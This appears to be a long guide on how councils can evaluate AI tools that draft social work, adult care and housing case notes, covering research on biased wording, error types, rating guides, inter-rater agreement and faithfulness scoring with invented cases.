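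Reminding workers about the bias may not help them resist it. Wilkins and Meindl (2021), in *A Randomised Controlled Trial of a 'Checklist' Intervention to Mitigate Confirmation Bias*, tested an eight-item checklist with 87 social workers and one student. The checklist included questions about whether the worker had looked for contradictory information and would recommend the same for a family of another ethnicity or class. It made no meaningful difference to confirmation bias. The trial was small, and it measured the bias with a logic puzzle about testing a rule, which is very different from a home visit. Still, a council that plans to rely on a reminder at the top of each AI draft should want better evidence than this trial provides.

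### Experiments on wording

None of this isolates the effect of wording, because a worker may keep a first impression based on what she saw, whatever the file contains. To measure that effect, a researcher has to keep the facts the same and change only the language.

The best-known experiment on this question comes from medicine. *Words Matter*, a training workshop on stigmatizing language for health professionals, cites it in arguing for such training. In 2018, Goddu and colleagues gave 413 medical students and junior doctors at an American teaching hospital one of two notes about an invented patient. The patient was a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain, and he had come to the emergency department during an attack. Both notes contained the same medical facts, but one described him as "narcotic dependent," used the word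 "refuses" about his oxygen mask, and mentioned that he had been hanging out with friends outside McDonald's. The other used "not tolerating" about the mask and left out McDonald's.

Readers of the stigmatizing note had more negative attitudes towards the patient than readers of the neutral note, averaging 20.3 compared with 25.1 on a scale from 7 to 35. The junior doctors also chose how to treat his pain, and those who read the stigmatizing note chose weaker treatment (4.7 compared with 5.3 on a scale from 2 to 7).

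Many readers could see that something was wrong with the note. Only 45% of those who read the stigmatizing version thought its writer had a neutral or positive attitude to the patient, compared with 88% of those who read the neutral version. Yet as a group, readers of the stigmatizing version still thought worse of the patient. Noticing that a description is unfair apparently doesn't protect a reader from it, so a social worker who recognizes that "reluctant to engage" is unfair may still be influenced by it.

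Goddu and colleagues took the stigmatizing phrases from real records, but they put about twenty differences into one note, and some were added details, such as the friends outside McDonald's, rather than changes of wording. Few real notes are likely to contain that much stigmatizing language. Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, found stigmatizing language in 2.5% of 48,651 American hospital admission notes, though more often in notes about Black patients. But a single phrase can have some effect. *Words Matter* also describes an experiment in which mental health professionals read about a patient described either as a "substance abuser" or in more neutral terms. Those who read "abuser" were more inclined to judge his character and to recommend punitive measures.

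The closest equivalent in social work is *Framing Family Risk in Child Protection* (2026), a randomised survey of 411 social workers. It examined how the narrative framing of a case shapes their view of the family's situation, its strengths and the risk to the children. Framing covers how someone tells the whole story, so it is broader than a single phrase. In *Reasoning and bias*, Enosh and Bayer-Topilsky edited real welfare files to test whether 105 child welfare workers judged poorer and minority families differently when the risk was the same. A council could use this method to study wording. It could remove the names from an old file, make a copy with three phrases changed, give each version to half of a team, and ask what they would do next.

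American research on real case notes shows that neutral wording can still mislead. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024) found that caseworkers often wrote detailed notes in a neutral, factual tone but chose which details to include, and that different caseworkers described the same kind of event differently. It cites police reports from a single case in which one officer recorded a house in fair condition with food in it and another recorded a dirty house with none. Replacing harsh words with mild ones would not remove these differences. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022), which used notes from one agency in the Midwest, similarly warns that case notes rest on workers' impressions and could carry bias into decisions.

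### The draft's first reader

The worker who has to approve an AI draft is the first person to read it. If reading it shifts her view of Ms Hall, she will be checking the draft against a memory it has already altered, so she could be misled even though she was in the room.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others used an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue in a given sentence that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

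Participants' opinions shifted too. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The shift was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction. Only 10% of participants who already agreed with the assistant's suggestions recognised that the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

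Laziness explains part of the effect on the writing. The effect was nearly twice as large among people who finished in under 160 seconds as among those who took four to six minutes, but the slower group still showed it. Social workers with a backlog of notes are likely to resemble the fast group.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, tested the idea again with 2,582 people and a better design. In the first of two experiments, people wrote about standardised tests in schools. The views of those who used the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than the views of those who wrote alone. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that the shift included the roughly 30% who accepted none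 of the suggestions. Another group read the same arguments as a plain list before writing, and the list had a weaker effect than the assistant. The second experiment covered subjects such as fracking and the death penalty. The researchers measured people's opinions weeks beforehand and again found a shift. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference.

These findings may only partly carry over to case notes. The researchers made their assistants one-sided on purpose, whereas a drafting tool may have only a slight slant or no consistent one. Participants were also giving opinions on public questions, while a social worker is describing someone she has just met. And most drafting tools produce a finished text, which may be more like reading the list than writing with the assistant. But reading alone can sway people. In *AI summaries in online search influence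 users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results, and those whose page included an AI summary reported attitudes closer to its stance than those whose page had none.

A subtler problem probably does carry over. *Reactive Writers* (2026) observed that people accepted only the ideas they agreed with, but could judge only the ideas the assistant showed them. A worker may correct every sentence she disagrees with in the draft about Ms Reed and still not think of the call to the school, because the draft doesn't mention it.

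Caseworkers do not always accept what a machine produces. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers discussing real cases with a computer-generated risk score in front of them. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to the extreme ones. If they treat wording the same way, a dramatic AI paragraph will influence them much more than a bland one. But a risk score is labeled as computer-generated, while an AI draft looks like the worker's own writing once she has approved it.

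### Summaries of summaries

Copying old text into new notes is so common in hospitals that doctors have a name for it, copy-forward. In social services, a worker who copies a paragraph at least has the chance to notice that it is out of date. A drafting tool can copy without anyone deciding to, and can change the words as it goes. Here is how Ms Hall's bus might travel through one year of invented records:

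- *January, case note drafted from a recording:* "Ms Hall missed today's appointment. She appears reluctant to engage."
- *April, chronology drafted from the case notes:* "January: Ms Hall did not engage."
- *September, assessment drafted from the chronology and the notes:* "There is a documented history of non-engagement."

Each entry is a fairly reasonable summary of the one before, but by April the word "appears" is gone, and by September one afternoon is described as a history. "Documented" is accurate, since the file now contains two documents. Both are based on the same missed bus, so the second adds no evidence, but a reader who counts entries will think it does.

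Qualifications are the details that summaries are most likely to drop, because a summary is meant to be shorter than its source. For example, if each summary kept a phrase like "according to her mother" four times out of five, the phrase would remain after three rounds of summarising only about half the time.

Reviewers usually check a draft against its source, but that would not reveal the problem here, because both the chronology and the notes support the sentence in the September assessment. A reviewer would have to go back to the January conversation, and by September the supplier may well have deleted the recording and transcript. The three entries might also come from three different products, in which case each supplier could correctly show that its own tool had summarised faithfully.

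People garble messages in the same way without software. Munro describes how relatives of a little boy, Darryn Clarke, told the police that they couldn't find him and feared his mother's boyfriend would injure him. By the time the message reached the duty social worker, it concerned a little girl in danger of neglect at a known address. He called, found nobody in, and didn't treat it as urgent. Inquiries found a serious communication error of some kind in 40% of the cases Munro studied.

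*Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) warns that language software that reuses case notes can easily lose the context that made them meaningful. We can still only guess how far a description in a real council's files drifts over several rounds of summarising. An easy way to find out would be to feed a tool its own summaries three times over and compare the last one with the original notes.

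### Reading one's own file

People who grew up in care have spoken about reading these descriptions of themselves decades later. The poet Lemn Sissay, who spent his childhood in foster care and children's homes in the north of England, tried for most of his adult life to get his file and received it in 2015. His memoir *My Name Is Why* (2019) sets his own memories beside documents from his time in care, including a letter in which his mother asked how she could get him back. Other adults who had been in care told researchers on University College London's MIRRA project that their files contained long gaps, blacked-out passages and judgemental remarks, and very little about what they had thought or said as children.

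People who request their files and then talk about them aren't a random sample, and their accounts can't show whether a remark changed a decision. But the accounts do show that the person a file describes may be its most careful reader. Drafting tools could improve these files by keeping more of a child's own words, or make them worse by turning those words into professional prose.

Few people get the chance to object to a description before it affects decisions. Munro cites a study in which 31% of parents said that professionals had made factually wrong statements about them at case conferences, and that they had felt unable to challenge these statements. The researchers suggested that the parents may have feared looking difficult. Ms Hall has reason for the same fear, because if she disputes "reluctant to engage" too forcefully, the worker may record that as well. She may have a right to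 ask for a correction, but she can't use it unless she knows the phrase is in her file.

### Testing the chain

The table grades each step in Ms Hall's story by the evidence for it.

| Step | Evidence from social services | Evidence from elsewhere | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unsupported or slanted description enters the file | The Victorian court report; differing accounts in American case notes | Stigmatizing language in 2.5% of hospital notes (Himmelstein and colleagues) | Shown |
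| Someone copies it forward | Messages distorted between people (Munro) | Copy-forward in hospitals | Likely, but of unknown frequency |
| It colours the next worker's reading | First judgements persist (Munro), though not necessarily because of wording | Goddu's experiment | Effect of wording mostly borrowed from medicine |
| The worker treats the person differently | Poor investigation of later allegations (Munro) | Weaker pain treatment for an invented patient | Effect of wording borrowed from medicine |
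| The person's reaction seems to confirm it | Parents' accounts | Labelling theory | Conjecture |

The last step has the least evidence. Ridge summarises a chapter in which a mother could do nothing to restore her standing as a parent, because each encounter with the social worker undermined it further. The mother's story fits the theory, but it is one parent's side of one case. Hall and his co-authors also argue that social workers too often hear parents' explanations as excuses. A separate article on mental health records, also called *Words Matter*, suggests as background that patients "may encounter a self-fulfilling prophecy", but did not test this. A proper test would have to follow real families over time and separate the effect of the label from the effect of whatever prompted it, which would be very hard.

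Even for the better-supported steps, much of the evidence comes from hypothetical cases. *Decision making biases in the allied health professions*, a review of research on bias among professionals such as therapists and social workers, counted 148 studies that used hypothetical scenarios and one that used real-life data. Only six looked at decisions about placing a child. Wording could affect real decisions less than it did in the experiments, because survey participants don't have to face a family or persuade a manager. It could also affect them more, because a real file may repeat the same phrase for years.

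### Labels that protect

Removing every negative description from a council's files would be dangerous. Sixteen of Munro's 45 inquiries criticised professionals for ignoring a family's history, and ten for missing a pattern of growing risk. Stephen Meurs died of malnutrition in the 1970s. His doctor knew that his mother was seriously depressed, a health visitor knew that she wasn't being allowed to see him, and a social worker knew that his grandfather and a neighbour had complained about his care. Nobody put the three facts together until after he died. A blunt warning copied into every record about him might have saved his life.

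There is also experimental evidence that marking a family as high risk can help it. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a randomised trial on 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, in which supervisors saw a computer-generated risk score alongside the usual records. Showing the scores led to more services and more foster care placements for the children with the highest scores, and changed little for the others. Later referrals for maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no sign that racial disparities had widened. A score differs from a written description, though, because someone can check how often high scores turn out to be right, and nobody does this for a word like "hostile".

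Euphemisms in a file can also harm people. A worker who read only of "some recent conflict" in the draft about Ms Reed might arrange for Darren to collect Noah. An evaluator who counted only harsh words would score that draft as an improvement.

Harsh and mild descriptions are both safer when the file includes the evidence for them. A later reader can't tell what happened from "Reluctant to engage", but can judge from "Missed one appointment on 14 January and rang that afternoon to say that her bus hadn't come" or "Darren put his hand round her throat on Saturday and threatened to kill her, according to Ms Reed, who called the police." The statement about Darren is far more damaging to him than an adjective would be, and it should stay in the file.

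## Choosing which descriptions to test in child welfare, adult care and housing

A drafting tool can produce thousands of sentences a week, most of which don't affect any decision. If a note wrongly records that Mr Shah made the housing officer a cup of tea, the error won't affect whether he keeps his home. An evaluator with two weeks and two colleagues needs a short list of the descriptions that matter. The best way to make one is to start with the decisions and then identify the descriptions that could affect them.

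For example, a council might want to test the tool its homelessness team uses. The evaluator collects about twenty recent decision letters and underlines the reasons officers gave, such as "chose to leave" or "has good family support". She looks up the legal test behind each reason, then searches the case notes for the phrases that led to it. Beside each phrase, she writes what a source would have to contain for the phrase to be fair. She also asks the officers what they look for when they open a file, because some phrases influence a decision without appearing in the letter.

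Each service needs its own list, since a phrase that costs someone help in one office can win it in another.

### Child welfare

"Failed to protect" is among the most serious descriptions a file can contain of a parent who hurt nobody. It implies that she knew, or should have known, about a danger and did too little. Local Government Lawyer's *Failure to protect* sets out guidance from an English case in which a man's single loss of temper and his violence towards adults were not enough to warn the mother that he might seriously injure a child. Under that guidance, courts should also be careful not to let such a serious finding become a "bolt on" to the question of who caused the injury.

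A source therefore supports the phrase only if it shows what the mother knew, when she knew it and what she could have done. "She remained in the relationship" shows none of that. The phrase seems to appear most often in descriptions of mothers. In *Gendered Attributions of Blame and Failure to Protect in Child Welfare Responses*, Azzopardi (2021) closely reads child welfare texts and argues that they hold mothers responsible for sexual abuse that somebody else committed. The test cases should include some where the mother did act, as Ms Reed did when she rang the school, to check whether the draft includes her action.

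The draft should also name whoever did the harm. In an audit of case files on domestic abuse, Research in Practice found much more jargon and more value judgements after professionals began discussing a referral. Some records said only "domestic abuse", with no details. A sentence such as "the children were exposed to domestic abuse" doesn't identify the abuser, so a reader may blame the only adult the note mentions.

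The description "non-compliant" is incomplete unless it specifies what the person did not comply with. A father who breaks a court order and a father who turns down a voluntary parenting course have both failed to comply with something, but the second was free to refuse. The source has to show what the worker asked for, whether the parent had to do it and whether he was able to.

"Disguised compliance" is harder to test. Community Care's *Rethinking ‘disguised compliance’ in child protection practice* (2025) quotes a definition in which parents appear to cooperate to allay professionals' concerns and end their involvement, and it traces the idea to a 1993 book on child deaths. Taken literally, the term is backwards, because the parent is hiding a failure to comply. Iriss' *Understanding disguised non-compliance in social work* therefore prefers "disguised non-compliance". The larger problem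 is that cooperation itself becomes evidence against the parent, so a social worker who would call Ms Hall non-compliant for missing appointments could also suspect her of disguising something if she attends them all.

When Wilkins listened to social workers talking to their managers, he found that they mostly used "disguised compliance" as a catch-all rather than for suspected deceit. Leigh, Beddoe and Keddell (2020), in *Disguised compliance or undisguised nonsense?*, similarly argue that social workers use a ready-made concept to rationalise their worries about resistant parents. A language model trained on text full of the phrase might well insert it whenever a worker dictates a vague doubt. A workable rule is that a draft may use the phrase only if the source contains a specific mismatch, such as a father saying he attends a drug clinic that has no record of him.

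### Adult care

Newcastle City Council records that summaries from Magic Notes inform care planning and assessments, so their wording can influence who gets support. Under England's Care Act 2014 regulations, an adult qualifies if an impairment or illness leaves her unable to achieve at least two of ten listed outcomes, such as washing, eating properly or using her home safely, and this has a significant impact on her wellbeing.

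Under the regulations, "unable" also includes people who can do something alone but only in significant pain or distress, at risk to themselves or others, or far more slowly than normal. Suppose a client, Mr Okafor, tells his social worker that he washes himself, but it takes an hour and a half and he has fallen twice getting out of the bath. "Mr Okafor is independent with washing" would be true in the everyday sense, but it could lead a manager to count washing as an outcome he achieves, when under the regulations he very probably doesn't.

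The phrase "managing well" can leave out a carer's help. If Mr Okafor's daughter sleeps on his sofa four nights a week and cooks all his meals, he is managing because of her. An English council must ignore a carer's help when it decides whether someone has eligible needs, though it need not provide care that the carer is willing to keep giving. A draft that presents the daughter's work as her father's own ability undermines that rule, and may hide that she needs help too.

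"Complex needs" usually has the opposite effect. It can get someone more hours of care or a specialist assessment, but it can also lead a care home to refuse him or a manager to decide that he can't live at home. The phrase doesn't identify his needs, so the evaluator should check whether the draft lists them and whether the source supports each one. The evaluator should also note both possible effects, because nobody can know in advance whether an unsupported "complex" will help or harm him.

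### Housing and homelessness

English councils must secure longer-term accommodation for people who are homeless, eligible, in priority need and not intentionally homeless, as Shelter's *Advising on vulnerability and priority need* explains. Eligibility depends mainly on immigration status, which documents can prove, so the test list can focus on priority need and intentional homelessness.

#### Intentional homelessness

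Under the government's *Homelessness code of guidance for local authorities*, someone is intentionally homeless if they lost their home because of something they deliberately did or failed to do, and the home was available and reasonable for them to stay in. Someone in priority need who is found intentionally homeless gets accommodation only for long enough to have a reasonable chance of finding their own.

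Wording matters when a case note describes rent arrears. A "persistent refusal to pay rent" may count as deliberate, but arrears caused by late benefits or by money troubles beyond the tenant's control generally should not, and both look the same on a bank statement. "Ms Doyle stopped paying her rent in March" and "Ms Doyle fell behind in March, when her benefits came five weeks late" could describe the same invented tenant, but only the second gives the officer the cause of the arrears, which is decisive under the code.

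Omissions can do as much damage. Even if it was Ms Doyle's partner who stopped paying, the council may find her intentionally homeless if she went along with it. The council should consider whether she was afraid of violence, but it can assume she went along with it if no material suggests otherwise. If she told the officer, "I didn't dare ask him about money," and the draft leaves that out, the file may contain nothing else to counter that assumption. Omitted statements of fear belong near the top of any housing test list.

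#### Priority need and vulnerability

Some applicants have priority automatically, including pregnant women, families with dependent children and people made homeless by domestic abuse. If a draft describes an assault as "relationship breakdown", a woman without children could therefore lose her automatic priority.

Most other applicants have to show that they are vulnerable. Under the *Current Homelessness Code of Guidance*, the test is whether someone would be "significantly more vulnerable than an ordinary person" if both became homeless. Shelter stresses that the question is how the applicant would cope without a home, not how she copes while she still has one. An officer in a hurry might not notice that "managing well in her flat" is therefore the wrong evidence.

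In housing, family support can count against an applicant if the council is satisfied that it will be consistent and predictable. LAG's *Hotak, Kanu and Johnson v Southwark LBC and Solihull MBC* summarises a 2015 Supreme Court judgment involving a man with learning and mental health difficulties. Southwark council had decided that he wasn't in priority need because his brother supported him. If a draft changes "my brother comes round when he can" to "he has daily support from his brother", it adds consistency that the source lacks. In adult care, the brother's help shouldn't affect whether the man's needs are eligible, so an evaluator can't reuse one service's list of descriptions to test the other.

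"Did not engage" also has legal force in a housing file. The council and the applicant agree a personalised housing plan listing the steps each will take. If the council decides that she "deliberately and unreasonably" refused to cooperate with those steps, the main duty to house her does not arise, though the council must still make suitable accommodation available. So a note that she missed a viewing needs to include the reason she gave.

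#### Anti-social behaviour files

Landlords build anti-social behaviour files over months from neighbours' complaints, diary sheets and visits, and may use them to seek an eviction. If the evicted tenant then asks the council for help, the council may treat them as intentionally homeless, so one description can affect both the landlord's decision and the council's. The most useful tests check whether the AI draft presents a neighbour's allegation as an allegation, treats three complaints about one night as one incident, and keeps the tenant's explanation. That explanation matters because shouting heard through a wall may come from a party or from a man attacking his partner.

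#### Other countries

These tests are particular to England. Scotland no longer uses priority need, and Wales is expected to abolish both priority need and intentionality in 2030–31, according to Mark Prichard's guide to the new Welsh legislation.

In the United States, local homeless services rank people for scarce housing, often with a questionnaire about health, risk and time spent homeless. The best known, the VI-SPDAT, gives a single adult up to 17 points, and a score of 8 or more suggests an assessment for permanent housing with support. Its developer has moved to phase it out and communities have adopted different replacements, so an evaluator needs the local scoring rules. Where the score comes straight from the person's answers, the wording of case notes can't change it. The notes matter where staff fill in answers from records or discuss candidates before offering a place. The main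 danger there is a description that is too mild, because someone who sounds capable may drop down the list.

### Drafting tools in housing

Beam sells its tool to housing teams for homelessness assessments, support plans, tenancy notes and incident reports. It says more than 200 councils, housing associations and homelessness charities use its tools. According to Housing Digital's *Homeless Link tests AI to ease admin burden* (2026), the charity Homeless Link is adding AI to In-Form, a case management system that hundreds of homelessness organisations use, and three of them are piloting the AI.

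The UK's housing ministry, MHCLG, is building its own tool, Local Transcribe, with five councils, including Birmingham and Haringey. MHCLG's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026) describes it as a successor to Minute that will start with housing. MHCLG's *Cutting admin, not corners* (2026) recounts an earlier three-month trial, with nine councils, of software that drafted personalised housing plans from assessment conversations. Local Transcribe will take over drafting these plans, so the same tool could draft the steps an applicant has to take and later the notes on whether she took them.

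No council, landlord, charity or supplier appears to have published an evaluation of how any of these tools describes people, so a housing body that wants to know how its tool describes tenants will have to test it itself. MHCLG checked its trial software for accuracy and bias but gave no figures, and it promises continuous bias checks on Local Transcribe. The Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government* covers over 400 users of the Minute pilot in 22 councils and reports their estimates of time saved. Housing LIN's *AI State of the Nation Report* (2026), a survey of specialist and supported housing, found that only eight of 33 respondents had evaluated their use of AI. The survey is small and covers every use of AI, but it suggests that evaluation is uncommon in the sector.

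### A scheme of error types

Once the evaluator knows which descriptions matter, she needs names for the ways a draft can get them wrong. The scheme below lists seven types of error, with invented examples. It leaves out plain factual mistakes and fabrications, which she should count separately.

| Error type | In the source | In the draft | Decision at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost attribution | "The man downstairs says I have parties every night. I don't." | "Ms Doyle has parties every night." | Eviction |
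| Inference stated as fact | Nobody answered the door on Friday. | "Mr Khan avoided the visit." | Child protection plan |
| Event turned into trait | "I forgot my tablets the week my husband died." | "She is forgetful with medication." | Move to a care home |
| Severity lowered | "He kicked the door in, so I ran to my sister's." | "She left after a relationship breakdown." | Priority need |
| Severity raised | "I get a bit low in winter." | "He has significant mental health problems." | Contact with his children |
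| Blame shifted | "My benefits came five weeks late and I couldn't pay." | "He did not prioritise his rent." | Intentional homelessness |
| Strength or context omitted | "I missed the viewing because I was in hospital." | "She missed the viewing." | Refusal to cooperate |
| Outdated label repeated | A 2014 note mentions heroin. A 2019 letter confirms recovery. | "He is a known drug user." | Place in supported housing |

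Severity has two rows, one for problems the tool exaggerates and one for problems it plays down, and the two counts should stay separate. If a tool exaggerates ten people's problems and plays down ten others', an average would show no bias, even though the tool has misdescribed twenty people.

The types overlap. "He did not prioritise his rent" both shifts blame and states an inference as fact. Raters can assign more than one type to a sentence, as long as the final count of faulty sentences includes it only once. Recording the types is useful because they need different fixes. A supplier might fix lost attributions by instructing the model to name the speaker, but that would not fix outdated labels, which need a date and a source beside anything the model takes from an old file.

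### Flattering errors and banned words

A council that relied on complaints to find errors would hear mostly about hostile ones. Few people complain that a note makes them sound too capable, and a violent man won't complain that it calls him supportive. If the supplier adjusted the tool to those complaints, its notes would probably become steadily milder, and it might produce more passages like the one in Victoria that praised the parents for their child's toys. The NSPCC, a British child protection charity, warns social workers against optimism based on how well parents engage rather than on concrete improvements for the child. A favourable description such as "Mum is engaging really well" therefore needs as much support in the source as "Mum is hard to engage".

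An error can make one person look better at another's expense. For example, if a man kicked the door in and the note records only a "relationship breakdown", the omission favors him and could harm his partner. For each error, the rater should therefore record whom the sentence describes and whom it could harm.

Banning certain words doesn't reliably prevent biased descriptions, although software can enforce a ban in an afternoon. A tool that can't use the phrase "disguised compliance" could still produce "Ms Hall attends every session, although her motives remain unclear". A ban would also block legitimate uses. If a judge has found that a mother failed to protect her son, the social worker has to record that in the file, and a housing officer can't apply the law on vulnerability without writing "vulnerable". Nor would a ban detect omissions, such as the sentence about the hospital that was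 left out of the draft.

A word list works better as a search tool. The evaluator can pull out every sentence that contains a listed phrase and compare it with the source. She should then read a random sample of the remaining sentences to find phrases she didn't think of.

### Writing the rating guide

Two people who read the same draft will often disagree about whether "struggles with routines" is fair. A rating guide gives them written rules and worked examples for deciding. Practitioners have to help write it because they know what action a phrase can trigger inside the organisation. An outsider wouldn't guess, for example, that "did not engage" can end a housing duty.

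People who have used the service should also help write it, because they know what it is like to read such phrases about themselves and what workers tend to leave out. The public seems to expect similar involvement. Polling by Nesta, a British innovation charity, found that 77% of UK adults think it important or essential to consult the public before an AI tool is used in social care. Nesta has also run 18 discussion sessions on Magic Notes. Such involvement seems rare, at least in supported housing, where Housing LIN found that five of 40 respondents had involved residents in decisions about AI.

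A group of six or eight is probably enough, with the two sides in equal numbers and the service users paid for their time. The evaluator gives them about thirty pairs of sources and drafts. Invented cases are best at this stage, because nobody then has to read a neighbour's file. Each member marks the objectionable sentences alone, before any discussion, so that the most senior social worker in the room doesn't settle every answer. Then they compare marks and explain them, and the evaluator turns the explanations into rules. An entry might look like this:

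- **Phrase:** "non-compliant", or any wording with the same meaning.
- **Passes if:** the source shows what the worker asked for, that the person had to do it and was able to, and that they didn't.
- **Example that passes:** "He did not comply with the court's order to hand over his passport", where the source confirms the order and his refusal.
- **Example that fails:** "She is non-compliant", where the source shows one missed appointment and a late bus.
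- **Borderline:** he missed two of five required sessions and gave a reason for one. Fail the draft if it leaves out the reason.

Members of the group may be answering different questions. A social worker may pass "presents as unkempt" because it is accurate, while someone who grew up in care fails it because it is insulting. Both can be right, so the guide should give separate scores for whether the source supports a description and whether its language is respectful. The people who spoke to Lacey wanted councils to monitor respectful language as well as bias and critical omissions.

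Raters need a separate procedure for omissions, because checking a draft sentence by sentence gives them nothing to mark when a fact is missing. The guide should require raters to read the source and list the facts that bear on the decision before they open the draft.

### Measuring agreement between raters

Before anyone uses the guide on real drafts, two raters should apply it separately to the same sentences. If they can't agree, a count of faulty sentences will depend on who did the counting. Suppose they rate 200 sentences, with these results:

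| | Rater B flags | Rater B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Rater A passes | 15 | 145 | 160 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

They agree on 170 sentences, or 85%, but much of that agreement could be chance, because most sentences are harmless. Each rater flags 20% of the sentences. If both flagged at random at that rate, they would both flag 4% of the sentences (0.2 × 0.2) and both pass 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so they would agree on 68% without any shared judgement.

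Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.17 / 0.32 ≈ 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A common convention calls 0.53 "moderate", though the cut-offs are arbitrary. The table shows that one or both raters flagged 55 sentences, but both flagged only 25 of them. That is too little agreement for a tool whose errors could cause someone to lose their home. With a sample of 200, the kappa is also quite uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.38 to 0.69, and should probably be wider because sentences from the same draft resemble each other.

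Kappa also depends on how common the errors are. If each rater flagged 5% of sentences and their judgments matched on 95%, chance agreement would be 90.5% and kappa only about 0.47. An evaluator should therefore report the table alongside kappa. They should also calculate agreement separately for each error type with enough examples, because raters may agree almost perfectly about lost attribution but hardly at all about shifted blame.

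The 30 disagreements show where the guide is vague. The raters discuss them, the group rewrites the rules that caused them, and the raters then rate new sentences, since they would remember the old ones. At least one pair should be a practitioner and someone who has used the service, because two social workers trained in the same office could reach a kappa of 0.9 by overlooking the same problems with "disguised compliance".

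## Checking a draft against what was said

Once two raters can agree on what counts as a fault, the evaluator can measure how often a tool's drafts contain one. She is measuring faithfulness, or how far the source supports the draft. The method is slow but fairly simple. She breaks the draft into claims, looks for each one in the source, and then checks whether the draft includes the source's important facts.

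### Sources, claims and marks

The evaluator needs the recording as well as the transcript, because a draft can match the transcript and still be wrong if the transcript contains errors. Beam deletes both within 120 days, so a council that uses Magic Notes has to arrange in advance, with people's agreement, to keep them for a sample of visits.

She also needs the tool's unedited draft, because a worker editing it may properly add things that nobody said aloud, such as a smell of gas or a child who wouldn't look at his father. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) labels such claims "beyond-transcript", because the therapists in that study based them on watching the patient, on the chart or on their own judgement. A tool that received only a recording had none of these sources. If its unedited draft of a phone call includes "the home appeared clean", the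 tool fabricated that sentence, even if the home is clean.

The raters then split each sentence into single claims, the smallest statements that could be true or false on their own. "Mr Shah is isolated and has stopped taking his medication" contains two. Each claim gets one of four marks:

- *Stated:* someone said it, and the draft keeps the speaker and the strength of what they said.
- *Reasonably inferred:* nobody said it, but the rater can point to lines in the source that support it.
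- *Unsupported:* nothing in the source supports it.
- *Contradicted:* the source points the other way.

Raters need a separate mark for inferences because otherwise they don't know how to classify them. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* tested AI summaries of doctors' phone calls about heart attack patients. When the model inferred from the vital signs that a patient was stable, raters labelled this a hallucination, although they didn't report it as inaccurate. How inferences are counted can also greatly change the result. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, cite a company's test in which counting reasonable inferences as supported cut the flagged rate on the same notes from 35.2% to 9.1%. Social work assessments probably contain more inference than medical notes, so a council should report inferred claims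 as a separate figure.

To find omissions, the raters list the decision-relevant facts before opening the draft, then look for each fact in the draft.

Finally, they weight each error by the decision it could change. One possible scale gives 10 points to a serious error, which could by itself change a decision about someone's safety, home or care. A moderate error, which could change such a decision when combined with other evidence, gets 3 points, and a minor error gets 1. Weighting can change which tool looks best. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* compared five language models on orthodontic advice and found that hallucinations were seven times as common as clinically consequential errors, and that the models ranked differently depending on which of the two was counted.

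The importance levels need written definitions with examples. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report that two language models barely agreed beyond chance (a kappa of 0.18) when they graded the importance of the same details without written rules. A different pair with written rules reached a kappa of 0.66.

### Scoring the draft about Ms Reed

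The invented draft about Ms Reed has four sentences, which split into seven claims.

| Claim in the draft | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| She has lost her temper with Noah. | Reasonably inferred | She "really shouted" on Monday. |
| She has a continuing difficulty controlling her emotions with him. | Unsupported | The source has one episode, with a cause and an apology. |
| Somebody is concerned about her drinking. | Stated | Her mother said so. |
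| The concern goes beyond one relative. | Unsupported | Nobody else raised it, and Ms Reed disputed it. |
| Something happened recently between her and Noah's father. | Stated | He came on Saturday night. |
| It amounted to "some conflict". | Contradicted | He put his hand round her throat and threatened to kill her. |
| She contacted the police. | Stated | "I did ring the police." |

The source supports four of the seven claims, so the draft scores 57% for faithfulness.

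To check for omissions, a rater might list nine facts that bear on Noah's safety. He had run into the road, Ms Reed shouted at him, and she apologised. Her mother complained about her drinking, and she answered the complaint. Darren put his hand round her throat and threatened to kill her. She rang the police and warned the school. The draft includes the call to the police in full and the complaint in part, without identifying her mother as its source, and leaves out the other seven facts.

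Adding the two counts together would count some faults twice, since "some recent conflict" and the missing threat are really the same error. Fox and colleagues' audit dealt with this by grouping findings that a single correction would fix, which reduced 618 findings to about 265 distinct errors. The same rule leaves four errors in the draft about Ms Reed:

- The shouting became a trait (moderate, 3 points).
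- The concern about alcohol lost its owner and her reply (moderate, 3 points).
- The assault became "some recent conflict" (serious, 10 points).
- The call to the school is missing (serious, 10 points, because a finding that she failed to protect Noah could turn on it).

The total is 26 points, 20 of them from the two serious errors. The weights are arbitrary, so the total means little unless it is compared with the scores of other drafts of similar visits. The evaluator should always also report the number of errors at each level.

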